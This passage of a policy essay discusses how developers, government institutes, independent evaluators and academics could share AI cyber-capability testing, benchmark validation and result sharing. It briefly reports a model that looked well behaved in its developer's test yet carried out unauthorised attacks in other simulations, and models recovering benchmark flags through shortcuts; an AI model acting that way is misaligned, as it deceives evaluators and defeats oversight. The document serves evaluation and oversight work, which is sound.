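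For example, suppose criminals attack 1,000 companies a year. They get in 40% of the time, gain control of important systems in half of those cases, and steal data in 20% of the cases where they gain control. That makes 40 thefts a year. A developer might estimate that its new model raises the last figure to 25%, which means 50 thefts. If outsiders think the model raises it to 40%, they expect 80. The two sides can see that they disagree about one number and design a test to measure it.

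This is a good use of the developer's knowledge, and it puts the first burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. But whoever writes the baseline decides which routes to harm it includes. Outsiders who check every probability in the example might never ask about attacks that begin with a bribed employee. They should therefore write their own list of routes before they read the company's.

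Participants also warned that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. By that rule, Goodfire, which helps OpenAI monitor and debug training, would be a poor choice to audit that training.

### A release test due in ten days

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten working days and needs to know whether it could break into a company's network without human help. By Stein and colleagues' reasoning, a public body should run the test, since the harm could be serious and the records would be sensitive. But an evaluation that occupies 10 to 100 people for a month would need 20 to 200 to finish in ten working days. An institute of AISI's size could not spare anywhere near 200 people. Extra staff also can't speed up every part of the work, because a simulated attack may run for hours however many people are watching.

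The institute should therefore use a test it has already built and checked. The scheme of Thurnherr and colleagues applies only if that test proves unusable, as ExploitBench might have been when OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had seen the answers. If the danger is near and no adequate test exists, they want the fastest group to build one, which will usually be the developer. But a public body would struggle to find the faults in a replacement within ten days. A reassuring score on such a new test deserves little weight, although a successful attack would still be convincing.

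The four groups could divide the ten days like this:

| Who | What they do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs its full set of automated tests, gives the outsiders the same version of the model with its filters off, and fixes what they find | It has the model, the computers and the power to delay |
| Government institute | Runs its own private attack simulation | The developer can't have trained on it |
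| Independent evaluator | Rereads a random sample of the developer's transcripts and repeats some of the tests | This catches scoring errors and weak elicitation, and fits into a few days |
| Academic researchers | Check the tests before the ten days begin, and advise if a result looks odd | They can't do a new study in time |

Before testing starts, the developer should write down which result would stop the release and what will happen if a test isn't finished. Neither scheme has a rule for unfinished tests. The developer should treat an unfinished test as missing evidence, and either wait or release the model without its most advanced cyber functions.

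Ten days can be enough to show that a model has an ability, but not to rule out rare behaviour. The earlier plan for ruling out a single rare behaviour took 11 days, so the developer shouldn't ask these testers to do that.

### A two-year study of a cyber benchmark

Suppose researchers have two years to find out whether a cyber benchmark predicts real attacks. They could compare each model's score with the number of attacks in which criminals used that model, but the records are poor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As attackers use AI more routinely, it also gets harder to tell what they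 could have done without it.

Even perfect records of attacks could make an accurate benchmark look wrong, because criminals may prefer a weaker model without safeguards to a stronger one that refuses to help them. High-scoring models might then appear in fewer attacks.

One company would also release too few models. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers average about two months between releases, or about 12 models in two years. As in the earlier correlation example, a sample that small cannot distinguish a nearly useless test from a very good one, so several companies would have to take part.

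The benchmark might not stay useful that long. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Once every new model scores close to 100%, researchers can't use the scores to explain why some models are more dangerous than others. They could prepare harder questions at the start, or record each model's score along with the time and computing power it needs to succeed.

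Researchers would learn more by testing one step of the risk model at a time. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and suggest uplift studies as a source of evidence. In the earlier example, the developer and the outsiders disagreed about whether the AI model would raise the success rate at the last step from 20% to 25% or to 40%. Researchers could give that task to two groups, one with the AI model and one without.

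Suppose 20% of participants succeed without the model and 40% with it. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points, which includes the developer's estimate of 5 points. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 11 to 29 points, which excludes that estimate. Finding 400 suitable people takes time and money, and the study would measure the gain from only one model. To test the benchmark, the researchers would have to repeat the study with several models and see whether those with higher scores helped people more.

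Evaluators could test dozens of models in automated attacks on defended networks, which are cheaper than human studies, and then run human studies on a few models whose scores cover the range. Finally, they could use incident records as a rough check. After two years, they might know whether the benchmark predicts a model's success against a defended network, and roughly whether it predicts how much a model helps people. They would probably still be unsure how well it predicts the number of real attacks.

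#### Who should do the study?

The published schemes help much less with this task. Stein and colleagues have no category for research into a test after evaluators have adopted it. They also leave academics out of their types of auditor because they were considering audits required by law, though they write that the appointed experts could include academics. Their reasoning can still be applied to the incident records, which are sensitive enough that a public body should hold them.

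Thurnherr and colleagues value grants to outsiders because they encourage replication and experimental methods, and suggest that companies could set aside part of their budget or computing power for the science of evaluation. But their process for dividing the work ends with choosing who will build a test. Their verification criterion assumes that someone can find out whether the test works, but they don't assign anyone that work, which may take years.

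Kalkar and colleagues rightly assign this work to validation institutions such as academic labs and measurement institutes, but their plan would give those institutions only anonymous, aggregate findings from the evaluators. The institutions couldn't detect a wrong answer key from an average failure rate, or match anonymous results to what a particular model did after release.

An academic group with a public grant should lead this study, because it can wait two years and has no product to defend. It should publish its predictions before it sees the outcomes. A government institute should hold the incident records and run the analyses that need classified information. Developers should keep old versions of their models running and supply counts of detected misuse. An independent evaluator could repeat the automated attacks, so that the result doesn't depend on one team's skill at elicitation.

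### When should several groups run the same test?

The field has only a few hundred specialists, which is a strong reason to give each group its own subject. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could build the tests that need the most access and run them for other countries. Kalkar and colleagues also want to avoid unnecessary duplication.

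If only one group tests for a danger, nobody else is likely to notice its mistakes. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If a second, equally skilled evaluator works independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If shared tools or assumptions make the second repeat the first one's mistake half the time, and it works independently otherwise, the chance is 19.5%. Two evaluators also produce more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of safe models, almost 10% of safe models will get at least one false alarm, so somebody has to settle the disagreements.

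Repeating a test can expose faults unrelated to the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model that scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one evaluation and 48.8 in another. The two groups had run the test with different software, and anyone who saw only one of the scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

Adding participants doesn't help much if they all depend on the same tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the July 2025 joint exercise, in which government institutes aimed to study evaluation methods more than the models themselves. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they tested two models in nine languages and used two other models as judges. Human annotators then checked the results, but they could see the judges' verdicts. Seeing them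 may have made the annotators more likely to agree, so any agreement is less informative.

The leading institutes built the analysis tools in all three of the network's joint exercises, according to Adan and colleagues. Some other members ran tests, and Australia ran its own in two exercises. Kenya has no recorded model runs in any of the three, and neither does Canada, although it is a rich country. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, which would share control more fairly. But to find errors, two institutes should also run the same part separately and compare results only at the end.

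Overlap is useful in risk modeling too. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected the field to need several risk models, as climate science does. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in the result, and if the answers differ, researchers can trace the difference to an assumption. Models that give different estimates of the damage may also show that the same safeguard would prevent the most. But comparing models helps only if they don't share a faulty input. One project that Jackson and colleagues discuss uses scores from Cybench, where AI models recovered a large share of their flags through shortcuts. Risk models that relied on those scores could all be wrong in the same direction.

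A sensible compromise is for the three groups to specialise in building tests and overlap in running them. Rerunning a set of long cyber tasks might cost about $10,000 in computing, while buying twenty undisclosed flaws for a new test would probably cost at least 100 times as much. A second run also takes staff time, and each additional group that sees private questions makes a leak more likely. It is still worthwhile when a release depends on a reassuring result, because a missed danger could do a lot of harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

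Running the same test again repeats its faults, however, so the second group should use a different method to check the most important claims. GPT-6 Astra looked very well behaved in OpenAI's test with planted targets, and only AISI's different simulations showed that it still carried out unauthorised attacks.

Somebody also has to pay for repeat evaluations, which rarely produce anything new to publish. Kalkar and colleagues propose protecting part of their compulsory industry fund for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. They also suggest a cheaper check from forensic science. An outside body would slip cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work and count how many they got right. This would not require a second team for every model, but it works only for questions with known answers.

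### How can fast testers and slow researchers share their work?

A release team may produce thousands of transcripts in a week and never look at most of them again. Researchers could spend months learning from them, but groups save their results in different formats. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats among the results they collected.

Their project, *Every Eval Ever*, offers a common format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record can show who ran the test, whether they worked for the developer, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. An optional file holds the individual questions, answers and scores, including the steps an agent took. If two groups get different results, the database keeps both. It can also convert results automatically from widely used evaluation software, including AISI's Inspect, so a release team wouldn't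 need to prepare its data by hand.

The format solves the easier part of the problem, but contributors can still leave out what they don't know or don't want to share, so a record may contain only a final score. The most important release tests are also the least suitable for a public database. Testers could save the results of these tests in the same format on a secure server and decide at the outset when researchers may see them, for example when the developer withdraws the model or evaluators retire the test.

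Workshop participants wanted to share the main insights from risk models widely but restrict detailed scenarios, numerical estimates and parts of a model's structure to trusted technical bodies. They also proposed legal protection for people who report a danger before anyone has fixed it, and a neutral body to collect such reports. Jackson and colleagues cite NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. AI testers might use a similar system to report a broken test or a near-miss without damaging their relationship with a developer.

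Researchers should send back something a release team can use within a few days, such as a corrected answer key, an estimate of how often the automated grader is wrong, or a shorter version of the test. They should also state which models the test still suits. Kalkar and colleagues point out that new evidence may show that a method misses something, so the method can stop being valid even if the system under test hasn't changed.

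People could also carry knowledge between the two kinds of work. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts ready so they can start quickly. An academic who had spent two weeks on a release test would know which of the test's weaknesses mattered most, and could study them afterwards.

Who does the testing should also change as researchers learn more. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation and healthcare first learned from continued access to companies' information, then wrote more standard guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. An AI institute could likewise leave a cyber test to private firms once researchers had shown what it predicts and how often it fails. The institute's staff could then move on to dangers that have no reliable test.
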